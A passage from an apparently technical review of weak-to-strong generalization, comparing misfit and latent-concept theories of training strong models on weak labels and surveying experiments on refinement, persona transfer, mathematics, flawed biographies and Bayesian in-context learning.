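For systematic mistakes, the claim can fail badly. Suppose there are K orthonormal concepts and the weak model follows the right one with strength 0.6. Projection adds the missing 0.4 in equal parts across all K concepts, which leaves an error of 0.16 · (K − 1)/K. With ten concepts this is 0.144, so projection removes only a tenth of the weak model's error. A language model presumably has far more than ten concepts, so projection would remove an even smaller share.

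Somerstep and colleagues call the projection an analogy, since a real trainer has no access to the separate concepts. The projection supports refinement less directly than they suggest, because refinement searches for the concept that best explains the examples rather than the closest mixture. This lets it get past (0.8, 0.2) and approach (1, 0). Having many rival concepts is also less of a problem for refinement, because each rival loses weight exponentially as the prompt grows. Under the theorem's assumptions, the number of examples needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of rivals.

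Projection is safer than refinement because projecting onto a convex set that contains the target can never increase the weak model's error. When the weak model is at (0.3, 0.6), closer to the wrong concept, projection gives (0.35, 0.65) and lowers the error slightly, from 0.85 to 0.845, whereas refinement with ten examples raised it to about 1.84. Projection also works for mixed targets. If the target is (0.8, 0.2) and the weak model is at (0.48, 0.12), the projected labels have an error of about 0.029, compared with the 0.08 that refinement approaches as its prompts get longer.

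### Two kinds of restriction

| | Misfit analysis | Latent-concept analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What is restricted | The functions the student can learn | The behaviours the strong model already has |
| What changes | The function applied to fixed features | The weights on the concepts |
| Where the target must be | In the student's class of functions | In the convex hull of the concepts |
| Comparator | The weak model | The weak model and the untouched strong model |
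| Recommendation | Train on the weak labels | Have the strong model write new labels first |

The difference in the first row affects what each theory can explain. In Charikar and colleagues' analogy, a speaker of Spanish and French learns Italian by combining familiar features in a new way. The student can give those features any weights, including negative ones, so it may end up with a behaviour that the strong model had never shown. In the latent-concept theory, alignment only changes how often the model uses each of its existing behaviours, so the model must already speak Italian. This assumes more about pre-training, but it also makes the set of possible answers much smaller, so more of the weak model's mistakes fall outside it.

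Which theory applies better depends partly on how the trainer fine-tunes the student. If they train only a final linear layer on fixed features, the misfit theorem describes the set-up closely. If they fine-tune the whole network, the student's function class is probably not convex, and it may be large enough to include a near-copy of the weak model. Charikar and colleagues report that the relation between gain and misfit held at least roughly in their tests with non-convex classes.

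The choice of comparison matters just as much. The misfit analysis assumes that the strong student has good features but no behaviour of its own before training, so the student can only be compared with the teacher. This assumption is reasonable for a raw pre-trained model with a new output layer, but not for a finished chat model.

Two other theories also find that training on weak labels can be enough. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the student's success to correcting wrong labels and extending right ones to inputs the teacher doesn't cover. As Somerstep and colleagues summarise it, this works if the strong model behaves well over neighbourhoods of similar inputs, so that mostly correct labels nearby can outweigh a wrong one. Wu and Sahai, in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study linear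 classifiers on Gaussian features, with more parameters than training examples. In classification, the student can correct a mistake completely because its score only has to fall on the right side of a boundary.

### Finding a feature within a known subspace

Misfit theory treats the strong model's features as fixed. Burns and colleagues saw gains even with fixed features, but the gains were larger when they fine-tuned the whole network, and they suggested that fine-tuning makes the relevant concepts more prominent in the model. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that this can happen in a small neural network, where the strong model learns a feature from a weak teacher by gradient descent.

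The task is reward modelling. Each input x is a list of d numbers that stands for a prompt together with a response, and the correct score is a sum over K tasks:

r(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + r₂(θ₂ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x)

Each task depends on the input only through one direction θₖ. The strong model's pre-training has narrowed each direction down to a task subspace, a smaller set of s dimensions that contains θₖ, but hasn't identified the direction itself. For example, pre-training might have identified the group of features relevant to politeness but not how they combine into a score. The strong model is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. The weak model is a smaller network that specialises in the target task and has already learned its direction, with some error.

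Training then differs from ordinary weak-label training in two ways. First, the strong model writes the responses used as training inputs, and the weak model scores them. Second, nearly all of these inputs must lie in the target task's subspace. The search then takes place in s dimensions instead of d, and the other groups of neurons receive little of the training signal.

Second, the trainer clips each weak score z to a narrow range around zero and replaces it with z · eᶻ. The scores in this model follow curves that have no overall linear or quadratic trend, so at first the raw score gives gradient descent very little information about which direction to move in. Since z · eᶻ is roughly z + z² for small z, the transformed score includes the square of the original, which does have a quadratic trend.

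This makes a large difference at the start of training, when a neuron's alignment with the right direction is only about 1/√s, or about 0.09 if s is 128. For the type of curve in Awano and Suzuki's simulation, transformed scores give a pull towards the right direction that is proportional to this alignment, while raw scores give one proportional to its cube, which is 128 times smaller.

Their main theorem states that a constant fraction of the target neurons come within about 1/√s of perfect alignment after roughly s^(3/2) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The input dimension d affects only those factors. An ideal version of the problem would need only about s examples. The extra factor of √s arises because an occasional input outside the subspace moves the neurons so much that training has to take smaller steps.

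A second result is that neurons for the other tasks stay close to their original directions if they overlap little with the target's subspace and the other tasks either have more neurons than the target task or count for less in the total score. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, the well-started target neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 after 10,000 steps, while the neurons for the other task stayed at about 1.

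Awano and Suzuki contrast this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on correct labels. In their simulation, the target neurons had not settled after 20 million steps, while the other task's neurons had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction. The supervised student received inputs from all d dimensions and raw scores, so it lacked both advantages just described, and the comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones. Under the theorem, a perfect teacher used in the same way as the weak one would do at least as well, because its error would be zero.

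The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the strong model will have a smaller alignment error on the target task than the weak model. Its bound on the strong model's error is never below the largest of three quantities: the error in the weak model's scores, the weak model's own alignment error and the share of inputs outside the target's subspace. If the weak model's direction is off by 0.05, for example, the bound is at least 0.05. When Awano and Suzuki write that the strong model "surpasses" the weak one, they mean that it learns the target feature and keeps its abilities on other tasks, which the weak model never had.

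So the theorem doesn't show that the student beats its teacher at what the teacher teaches. It comes closer to passing the stricter test, since training makes the strong model better at the target task and leaves its other features almost intact. The misfit theorem, by contrast, guarantees an advantage over the teacher but doesn't involve a comparison with what the strong model could do before training.

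Even the claim about other abilities covers only the features, because Awano and Suzuki don't analyse the training of the output layer, which turns the features into a score. They note that fitting this layer to the weak model's scores would push its weights for the other tasks towards zero, because those scores contain no information about those tasks. They suggest adding a penalty for moving the output weights away from their starting values, much like the one in the linear mixture model.

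The theorem also assumes that the strong model already generates nearly all its inputs from the target task's subspace. To do this, the model must already have identified the intended task, which is something refinement has to achieve. That is plausible if the prompts make the task obvious, but in the pirate example the whole problem was to work out the intended behaviour from weak labels.

### How much depends on the starting point

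Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examine the role of pre-training more directly, in a model with a single task. The correct answer is f(v* · x), where f is a known curve and v* is the direction to be learned. The weak labels use a different direction in place of v*. The inputs vary most along one direction, and pre-training consists of finding it from unlabelled data. This direction is a useful starting point if it happens to lie close to v*.

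Without pre-training, the strong model starts in a random direction, which in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to the target. If the number of training examples is proportional to the number of dimensions, the model makes essentially no progress on these tasks, even with correct labels, because random variation in the examples outweighs the faint signal.

If pre-training puts the strong model close enough to the target, Yao and colleagues prove that it stays in the same region during training on weak labels. Their upper limit on its squared distance from the target falls over time towards

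7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

The first term depends on the step size δ, which the trainer can reduce. The second depends on φ, the largest gap between the average training signals from weak and correct labels, and μ, which measures how strongly correct labels would pull the model towards the target. More training doesn't remove this second term. Pre-training thus determines whether the strong model can learn anything from the weak labels, and the weak model's systematic error limits how close to the target the theorem can guarantee the strong model will get.

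The theorem doesn't prove that the strong model outperforms the weak one, because it doesn't compare this limit with the weak model's distance from the target. It also applies only when the strong model starts so close to the target that it has little left to learn. The maximum starting distance ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for three common types of curve, whereas in simulations the method worked from as far away as about 50 degrees.

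In those simulations, students with a good start quickly became better than the weak model, but with longer training they slowly drifted back towards its level of error. This resembles the two-concept example with a prior of (0.7, 0.3), where the best student had gone only part of the way towards the weak model. The student keeps its advantage only if training stops in time, and without correct labels the right stopping point is as hard to judge as the right penalty strength.

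Yao and colleagues then tested real language models, building students on 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved during pre-training. The teachers were models from the same two families with about one billion parameters, and their weak labels marked which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. Students built on the earliest versions, such as the first 15 or so of Pythia, did worse than their teachers. Students built on later versions outperformed their teachers, and performance then levelled off with some fluctuation.

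This is good evidence that pre-training matters, but it supports the misfit theory's assumptions more than the latent-concept theory's. Yao and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, and such layers form the convex class in Charikar and colleagues' theorem. They also found that the students did best when a linear probe could read the relevant concepts accurately from the features. On the harmlessness data, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation among the Pythia students. We would expect roughly this when the student is a linear layer too, since the probe measures how closely the student's class can match the target. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if training could change the whole network, or whether the later versions of Pythia and OLMo could have judged the responses just as well from a prompt with a few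 examples.

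## Experiments with language models: persona, mathematics and explanation

The simplest alternative to training a student on weak labels is to put a few of them in its prompt. Burns and colleagues compared the two methods in 2023, before the latent-concept theory existed. Prompting worked well for the largest students but badly for smaller ones. Correct labels in the prompt worked better than weak ones, so the errors in the weak labels did some harm.

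These were seven language classification tasks, and similar questions probably appear in the pre-training text. Burns and colleagues suspect that this helps prompting more than fine-tuning. In the theory's terms, a familiar task already has a large weight in the concept prior, unlike a behaviour that nobody has written down.

Weak-label training can also work on models that cannot be prompted. In a small test with images, AlexNet, an old image classifier, supplied the labels for a student pre-trained without any labels, and the student became much more accurate than AlexNet.

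### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Proposition 3.2 implies that, with enough weak labels, a student learns its teacher's systematic mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw this begin to happen. In many cases, their students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if the students had learned some of the mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data.

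Stopping training at the best moment, as judged by correct labels, would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling. Using weak labels to choose the moment gained only about 5 of those 15 points. The same difficulty arose in choosing the penalty in the two-concept example, where selecting by held-out weak labels favoured the student that copied the most.

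However, the students were far from copying every mistake in the weak labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they have more capacity to learn them. Training on weak labels also made the right answers easier to read from the network's internal activations. A linear classifier trained on these activations with correct labels scored 72% before this training and 78% after, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. A short round of weak-label training can therefore bring out the intended task while also teaching some mistakes. The theorem describes the end point of this process, but the experiments stopped well before it.

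### A persona from a hundred answers

In 2024 Somerstep and colleagues designed the pirate task to score the wanted behaviour separately from the strong model's own ability. The weak models, Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and a small Gemma model, answered questions from Dolly, an open collection of instructions, as pirates. The first 100 questions formed the training set. The strong models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned chat models that are now dated. They trained on either the weak models' answers or refined versions of them, under a general instruction that didn't mention pirates.

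The test questions came from 100-question versions of TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests to an assistant. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 10 for content and for style. It did this ten times per answer, and the final score is the average.

Training on the weak labels taught the model the persona but lowered its content score well below the original model's, and weaker teachers lowered it more. When asked how porcupines attack, GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on Falcon-7B's answers replied in pirate talk that they shoot their quills at their enemies, which is a myth. GPT-4o scored the answer 8.25 for style and 3.15 for content. With refined labels, content scores were close to or above the original model's.

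The student presumably didn't learn the porcupine myth from 100 answers to other questions, so it seems to have become less accurate in general rather than just copying individual errors. It may have learned to give short, joking answers, or to be careless with facts. The weak models' instructions to respond in the style of a pirate even if they didn't know the answer may have encouraged this carelessness.

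The content score isn't a pure measure of accuracy either. GPT-4o was also told to consider helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail, so a brief joke could lose points without containing a false statement. Averaging ten ratings reduces random variation but doesn't remove any systematic bias in GPT-4o's scoring, such as a bias towards answers that resemble its own. This is a real concern because GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model of the same family.

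The experiments were also small, and the GPT models cost about $160 in total. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 2, an average over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.2. Differences of a few tenths of a point could therefore be noise, but the drops in content from weak-label training seem too large for that.

The weak models got the pirate persona from a short instruction, and a trainer could give GPT-4o-mini, the strong model, the same instruction instead of training it on weak labels. The task is useful for studying how a behaviour passes from one model to another. But human supervision is hard because people may be unable to state what they want or check whether they got it, and the task leaves this out.

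### Content against style

Somerstep and colleagues also compared refinement with two variants of weak-label training, using GPT-4o-mini as the final student. In one, bootstrapping, the weak model's answers are used to train GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose answers are then used to train GPT-4o-mini. Burns and colleagues had used longer chains of this kind, with clear gains on chess puzzles, small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

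The other method is a stand-in for the confidence objective from 2023. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, that objective had raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't let customers change the training objective, so Somerstep and his co-workers included every question twice in the training data, once with the weak label and once with the strong model's own answer.

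| Method | Weak labels from | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Llama-2-7B | 7.33 | 7.99 | 8.08 | 6.71 |
| Refinement | Gemma | 7.07 | 7.70 | 8.12 | 6.26 |
| Refinement | Mistral-7B | 7.07 | 7.85 | 8.26 | 5.74 |
| Refinement | Falcon-7B | 7.58 | 5.70 | 8.20 | 4.10 |
| Bootstrapping | Llama-2-7B | 3.79 | 8.42 | 6.14 | 8.65 |
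| Bootstrapping | Gemma | 5.29 | 8.47 | 7.03 | 8.31 |
| Bootstrapping | Mistral-7B | 3.12 | 7.87 | 4.59 | 7.30 |
| Bootstrapping | Falcon-7B | 2.88 | 4.49 | 3.19 | 3.66 |
| Stand-in for confidence objective | Llama-2-7B | 7.92 | 2.38 | 8.58 | 2.42 |
| Stand-in for confidence objective | Gemma | 6.45 | 5.65 | 8.33 | 3.14 |
| Stand-in for confidence objective | Mistral-7B | 7.18 | 3.57 | 8.26 | 2.74 |
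| Stand-in for confidence objective | Falcon-7B | 6.14 | 3.57 | 7.41 | 2.84 |

With Llama-2-7B's labels on TruthfulQA, bootstrapping gives the best style but poor content, and the stand-in gives the best content but hardly any pirate style. Refinement nearly matches the better of the two on each score. The linear model predicts this pattern. Bootstrapping moves the student towards the weak model, and adding the strong model's own answers moves it back towards its starting point, as a larger penalty would. Both methods leave the student on the line between its starting point and the weak model.

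Averaged over the four teachers, refinement scores lower than bootstrapping on style on AlpacaEval (5.7 compared with 7.0) but higher on content (8.2 compared with 5.2). On TruthfulQA, the two methods have the same average style score, 7.3, and refinement is 3.5 points ahead on content. The persona may carry over less well to AlpacaEval because the requests there are less like the short factual questions in the prompt.

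After refinement, content scores on TruthfulQA range only from 7.07 to 7.58 across the weak models that supplied the labels, compared with 2.88 to 5.29 after bootstrapping. Style scores still depend on the weak model after refinement, and Falcon-7B's labels give the lowest style scores under both methods. This fits the theory, in which the weak labels determine which concept the strong model uses but not how well it carries that concept out.

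The stand-in is a poor test of the original confidence objective. That objective strengthens the student's own predictions on a classification task with a few fixed answers, whereas doubling the data gives the student two conflicting ways to answer every question. If ordinary answers score 1 for style and pirate answers score 8, we would expect an average score of 2.38 from a student that talks like a pirate about one time in five. We can't tell from the averages whether this happened or whether every answer was slightly pirate-like, as the linear model predicts.

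### Mathematics

In mathematics, the aim is to make the strong model more accurate than it already is. Somerstep and colleagues used weak labels from *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), in which Yang, Ma and Liu had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and a small Gemma model on correct solutions to half of the training questions and collected the models' solutions to the other half. GPT-4o graded the strong student's answers to test questions, giving a point only if both the reasoning and the final answer matched the answer key.

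Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on the weak labels did not improve its performance on GSM8K or MATH with any of the three teachers, whereas training it on refined labels did. Refined labels also worked better than weak labels for GPT-4o-mini, but they added little to the untouched model's performance, and Somerstep and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated methods may be necessary.

We would expect small gains if GPT-4o-mini already answered in the right way. OpenAI had trained both strong models to be helpful assistants, and an assistant given a word problem will normally try to solve it. The model would then put little weight on unwanted concepts, leaving little for the examples to remove. But this makes the improvement in GPT-3.5-Turbo harder to explain, since it had also been trained as an assistant.

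The strong model may have learned a format from the weak labels. The weak models had trained on the data sets' own solutions, so their answers probably followed the same layout, and a strong model that saw them as examples would tend to adopt it. A judge comparing the reasoning with the answer key might then find more matches. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on its own solutions, written without any weak examples, would be a useful control. The published comparison covers only the untouched model and the student trained on weak labels, so it can't separate the effect of the examples from that of training on self-written solutions.

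It is also unclear what the latent concept would be. It could be the data set's layout, a habit of working step by step, or correct reasoning itself. A student could easily infer the layout from flawed solutions, but those solutions lack correct reasoning. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) more clearly separates what the teacher and student each contribute. Its teachers have been trained to write out long chains of reasoning but have limited ability, and its stronger students haven't had that training. The habit of reasoning at length can then be compared to the pirate's voice, and the student's greater capacity to GPT-3.5's knowledge of films. One version of the method trains the student on all the teacher's reasoning, whether or not the final answer is correct.

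### Keeping the answers that agree

Yang and colleagues ran their own experiments with Llama-2-70B as the strong model. This was a pre-trained model whose abilities hadn't been fully drawn out, so it avoids the problem of starting with a finished assistant. They too found that training on all the weak solutions worked poorly for mathematics. Their alternative begins with something close to refinement:

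1. Put four randomly chosen weak solutions in a prompt and have the strong model solve the remaining questions.
2. Keep only the questions on which the strong and weak models reach the same final answer.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on the weak solutions to these questions, its own solutions, or both.

Agreement is a useful sign of correctness because two models are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance. Suppose the weak model solves 40% of the questions and the strong model 60%, and whether one succeeds is independent of whether the other does. If they give the same answer in only 5% of the cases where both are wrong, 95% of the answers they agree on are correct. If they give the same answer in half of those cases, only 67% are correct. The strong model has read four weak solutions, so it could well repeat their mistakes. The filter probably also favours easy questions.

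With Gemma as the only teacher, the student after this stage scored 27 percentage points higher on GSM8K than one trained on all the weak solutions. A further stage, which used the weak model's mistakes, added 8.5 points. In one example, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice that number. The weak model's solution omits the doubling and gives 15. The improved strong model produces several solutions that reach 25, and training then makes these more probable than the weak solution. Direct training would have trained the strong model to give 15, while Somerstep's refinement would have discarded that answer.

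On the hardest MATH questions, the final student outperformed a strong model trained on correct solutions. The gain was much smaller on OlympicArena, a very difficult set of problems, where Llama-3-8B taught Llama-3-70B and the full method beat ordinary weak-label training by 3.2 points. These results are good evidence that a trainer can improve on ordinary weak-label training without having correct answers to the student's training questions. They are weaker evidence for refinement in particular, because the filter and the later training on mistakes also contribute to the gains.

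### A comparison with GPT-4o's answers

In their 2025 paper, Somerstep and colleagues returned to GSM8K and trained GPT-3.5-Turbo separately on weak labels, refined labels and answers from GPT-4o. Training on the weak labels again did not improve its mathematics. The refined labels gave better results than the weak ones, and GPT-4o's answers gave the best results.

They treat GPT-4o's answers as a stand-in for the target distribution and say the gap illustrates the error that refinement leaves. But the target in the theory is what GPT-3.5-Turbo itself would say if it were aligned, and GPT-4o is a more capable model. Its solutions may contain methods that GPT-3.5-Turbo doesn't have under any concept, and no reweighting of concepts could supply them. A closer stand-in would be GPT-3.5-Turbo's own solutions, with the incorrect ones removed using the answer key. The experiment shows that someone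 with access to a better model can improve on refinement, which is not quite the theorem's claim.

### Explaining by analogy

The explanation task of Somerstep and colleagues is closer to a real use of a very capable model, which may have to explain difficult subjects to people. GPT-4 wrote the science questions, and the weak models answered them with analogies. As in the persona task, training on the weak labels taught the strong model the technique but reduced its accuracy. Refinement taught the technique without reducing accuracy.

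The experiments also tested infer-and-respond, in which the strong model first describes the weak labels' common style in a sentence. This improved the style scores and kept the content scores up on both the persona and explanation tasks. The result supports the idea that naming a concept transfers it more completely than a few examples do, at least when the strong model knows what kind of concept to look for.

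Length may also have affected the accuracy scores. The weak model was prompted to write fewer than five sentences, so a student trained on its answers would learn to be brief, and GPT-4o might rate a brief explanation as less accurate. A one-sentence summary of the technique needn't mention this limit, and the relabelled answer about crossing a crowded city, for example, is well over five sentences long.

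### Biographies with deliberate errors

Somerstep and colleagues tested ask-to-improve, which corrects one weak answer at a time, on biographies of women in 52 male-dominated jobs. They had a GPT model, rather than a weak model, create the flawed labels by writing accurate biographies and then rewriting them with factual errors. After training, the students wrote new biographies of the same women, and GPT-4o rated their accuracy from 0 to 10. The students also wrote short stories about a person in each job.

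| Strong model | Training labels | Accuracy | Share of stories about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | None (untouched) | 8.97 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Flawed biographies | 7.80 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Improved biographies | 9.03 | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None (untouched) | 8.76 | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Flawed biographies | 6.81 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Improved biographies | 8.77 | 98% |

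The improved labels restored the accuracy lost with the flawed ones and kept nearly all of the change in behaviour. With one story per job, the difference between 96% and 100% is only two stories. GPT-4o-mini had little to learn because it already wrote 92% of its stories about women.

The accuracy test is narrower than the one in the persona task because it covers the same women as the training biographies. It shows that errors in training can displace facts the strong model knew, and that asking the model to correct the errors before training largely prevents this. It doesn't show whether a student trained on the flawed biographies would also become less accurate about other people.

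### Choosing the right cluster

Somerstep and colleagues also tested the clustering version of latent concept identification, which fine-tunes the strong model on the group of its own answers most similar to the weak labels. They used the pirate task again, with the same four families of weak models and GPT-4o-mini as the strong model.

The methods ranked as the theory predicted. Weak-label training reduced accuracy. Refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona, while the identification procedure transferred the persona with no loss of accuracy. Refinement's incomplete transfer fits the proof that it leaves some weight on the wrong concepts, although a fine-tuned student might not fully adopt a style for other reasons, such as too few examples.

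The test assumes that the hardest part of the problem, getting pirate answers from the strong model, is already solved. The sample must contain many pirate answers for them to form a group, but GPT-4o-mini rarely talks like a pirate unless asked. Somerstep and his co-authors assume that the base model is a mixture of a desirable and an undesirable persona, and they don't explain how they obtained the pirate answers. Once a trainer has accurate pirate answers from the strong model, fine-tuning on them should work well. The weak labels only have to indicate which of two very different groups to use.

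With an ordinary chat model, finding those answers could take more compute than any other step. If GPT-4o-mini talked like a pirate once in every 10,000 answers, the trainer would have to sample about a million to collect 100. Refinement avoids this extra sampling because the examples in the prompt make pirate answers common before the trainer collects any.

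## Tests of whether prompted models infer concepts from flawed examples

Refinement works in theory because the strong model updates its concept weights by Bayes' rule and scores each weak label as a noisy version of a good answer. A real language model might do neither. Researchers have tested the first assumption directly, mostly with coin flips and other simple data. The evidence on the second is less reassuring and comes mainly from experiments that put wrong labels in prompts.

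### Networks trained on known mixtures

The clearest support for the Bayesian account comes from small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Researchers choose the mixture of tasks, so they can calculate the exact Bayesian prediction and compare it with the network's. The predictions of Pathak and colleagues' regression networks were close to the Bayesian ones.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that such networks learn two kinds of predictor, one that does Bayesian inference over only the tasks in the training data and one that does it over the wider family those tasks came from. In refinement, a network that considers only its training tasks would filter out most of a weak model's mistakes, while one that considers the wider family would learn them from enough examples. Both follow Bayes' rule, so knowing that a model is Bayesian isn't enough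 to predict whether it will reject mistakes.

Nobody knows the mixture behind a large language model's training text, so we can't calculate what the model should infer from five pirate answers. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, Xie and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. Tests on large models therefore use very simple data or look for properties that any Bayesian learner must have.

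### The martingale test

Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin and gives heads a probability of 0.7. It then samples 25 more flips from its own predictions, adds them to the prompt and predicts again. These flips contain no new information about the coin, so over many repetitions the average prediction should still be 0.7. This is the martingale property, and a Bayesian learner must have it whenever the order of the observations doesn't matter.

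Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. With 25 made-up coin flips, most models stayed within the 95% range of a Bayesian reference model, though GPT-4 failed on two of the three coins. With 100 flips, more models fell outside that range. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in words, which described whether patients had a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

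This is less damaging to refinement than it sounds, because the strong model never sees its earlier answers as examples, so small deviations can't build up from one question to the next. They do build up when a model keeps reading its own output, which is why Falck and colleagues kept their sequences short. If a model goes wrong on 1% of steps, about 22% of 25-step sequences contain an error, and 63% of 100-step sequences do. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) adds that a test based only on a model's samples makes it hard to separate the model's underlying probabilities from artefacts of sampling.

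Sensitivity to order is more of a problem, because the refinement theorem treats the examples as independent, so their order shouldn't matter. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that real models fail this requirement and measure how much worse their predictions are as a result. After 256 random binary symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's prediction loss was 0.020 bits higher than that of Bayesian predictions, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 bits higher. Guessing a fair coin flip gives a loss of one bit, so these differences are small. (Both figures include a safety adjustment that mixes in 1% random guessing.) The predictions were also closer to Bayesian inference than to using the observed frequencies, especially when the models had seen few symbols.

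Chlon and colleagues also prove that averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the examples never increases the expected loss. A trainer could get some of this benefit by shuffling the examples for each question, since a student trained on the resulting answers learns roughly their average.

### How much each example counts

A model's predictions can move in the right direction even if it gives each example too much or too little weight. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that open models such as Llama-3.1-8B started with a bias towards heads. Models without instruction tuning kept giving heads a probability of about 60–80% even when the prompt stated a different figure. Including flips in the prompt had more effect than stating the probability, which is encouraging for a method that relies on examples. But when the coin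 changed halfway through 100 flips, Bayesian updating matched the models' predictions well only if older flips counted for less.

Fading evidence would limit refinement. If each new example cut the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, even a very long prompt would provide no more evidence than ten full examples. In the two-concept example, the average log-odds would level off at 8, and the wrong concept would keep a small weight however many examples were added.

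The closest test to the pirate task comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 yes-or-no answers from a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and measured how often it answered new questions in the same way. They modelled the log-odds of the persona as

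b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b stands for the concept prior, and γ and α describe how evidence accumulates. They also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. This shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, as a change in the concept prior would. With one more parameter for steering, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data.

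This is good evidence that something like a concept weight exists in a real chat model. It is weaker evidence for Bayes' rule, under which α would be zero and each example would count equally. With α = 0.5, it would take 100 examples to provide as much evidence as ten would under Bayes' rule. Also, every example in the main tests matched the persona. In the formula, mismatched examples count against a concept, so if 20% of the examples were wrong, 60% of the net evidence would remain. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test whether real models behave this way.

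The evidence is mixed on whether larger models update better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, across five model families, larger and more capable pre-trained models were more consistent with the theorem. In the coin-flip test of *BayesBench* (2026), small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently became too confident. Overconfidence is a risk in refinement because a few unlucky examples can make a model confident in the wrong concept.

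Newer models can also reason before they answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models eight invented classes of protein, a starting probability for each, and exact rules linking the classes to the results of experiments. The models had to state new probabilities after each of up to six experiments. Without reasoning, they ended up giving the right class a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal learner did. With reasoning, recent open models such as Gemma-4-31B came very close to the exact answer. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output of simulations it hadn't run, but did almost as well as the ideal learner once it could run code.

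Filbry and colleagues listed all the hypotheses, so their models only had to do the calculation. In refinement, the strong model has to come up with the concepts itself. A reasoning model might well work out that the examples come from a pirate who gets facts wrong, but it would then have to decide whether to copy the mistakes as well as the voice.

### Wrong labels in prompts

Early results suggested that mistakes in examples hardly matter. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice data sets. The researchers gave the models 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones, about half of which are wrong when there are two possible labels. Scores fell by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when every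 label was wrong, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J lost about 10 points on classification and still did better than with no examples.

The models seemed to use the examples mainly to learn the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect. This helps refinement when the strong model already knows the task. It also means that short labels may do little to teach the model a behaviour it wouldn't otherwise choose.

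*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) challenged this conclusion. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, accuracy was 90% with correct labels, 59% when half were wrong and 49% when all were wrong. Accuracy was 75% without any examples, so the half-wrong examples were worse than none. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell only from 54% with correct labels to 45% when all were wrong.

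Model size also affects how closely models follow incorrect labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested five families of models with 16 examples per label, flipping an increasing share of the labels. The accuracy of small models changed little. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when all were flipped. A model that copied the flipped labels perfectly would have scored about 10%. Google's largest PaLM models also followed flipped labels, with accuracy as low as 31%.

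The Bayesian account can explain much of this. When half the labels are wrong on a two-label task, the examples support the usual meaning and the reversed meaning equally, so the model keeps whichever it favoured beforehand. When all the labels are wrong, every example supports the reversed meaning. The poor result with half-wrong labels on SST-2 suggests a third possible concept, in which the labels are unrelated to the text.

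Following flipped labels isn't necessarily a failure, because someone who supplies 32 consistent examples may want the labels reversed. But a model that is good at learning unusual rules from examples can also learn one that nobody intended, which is a danger for refinement.

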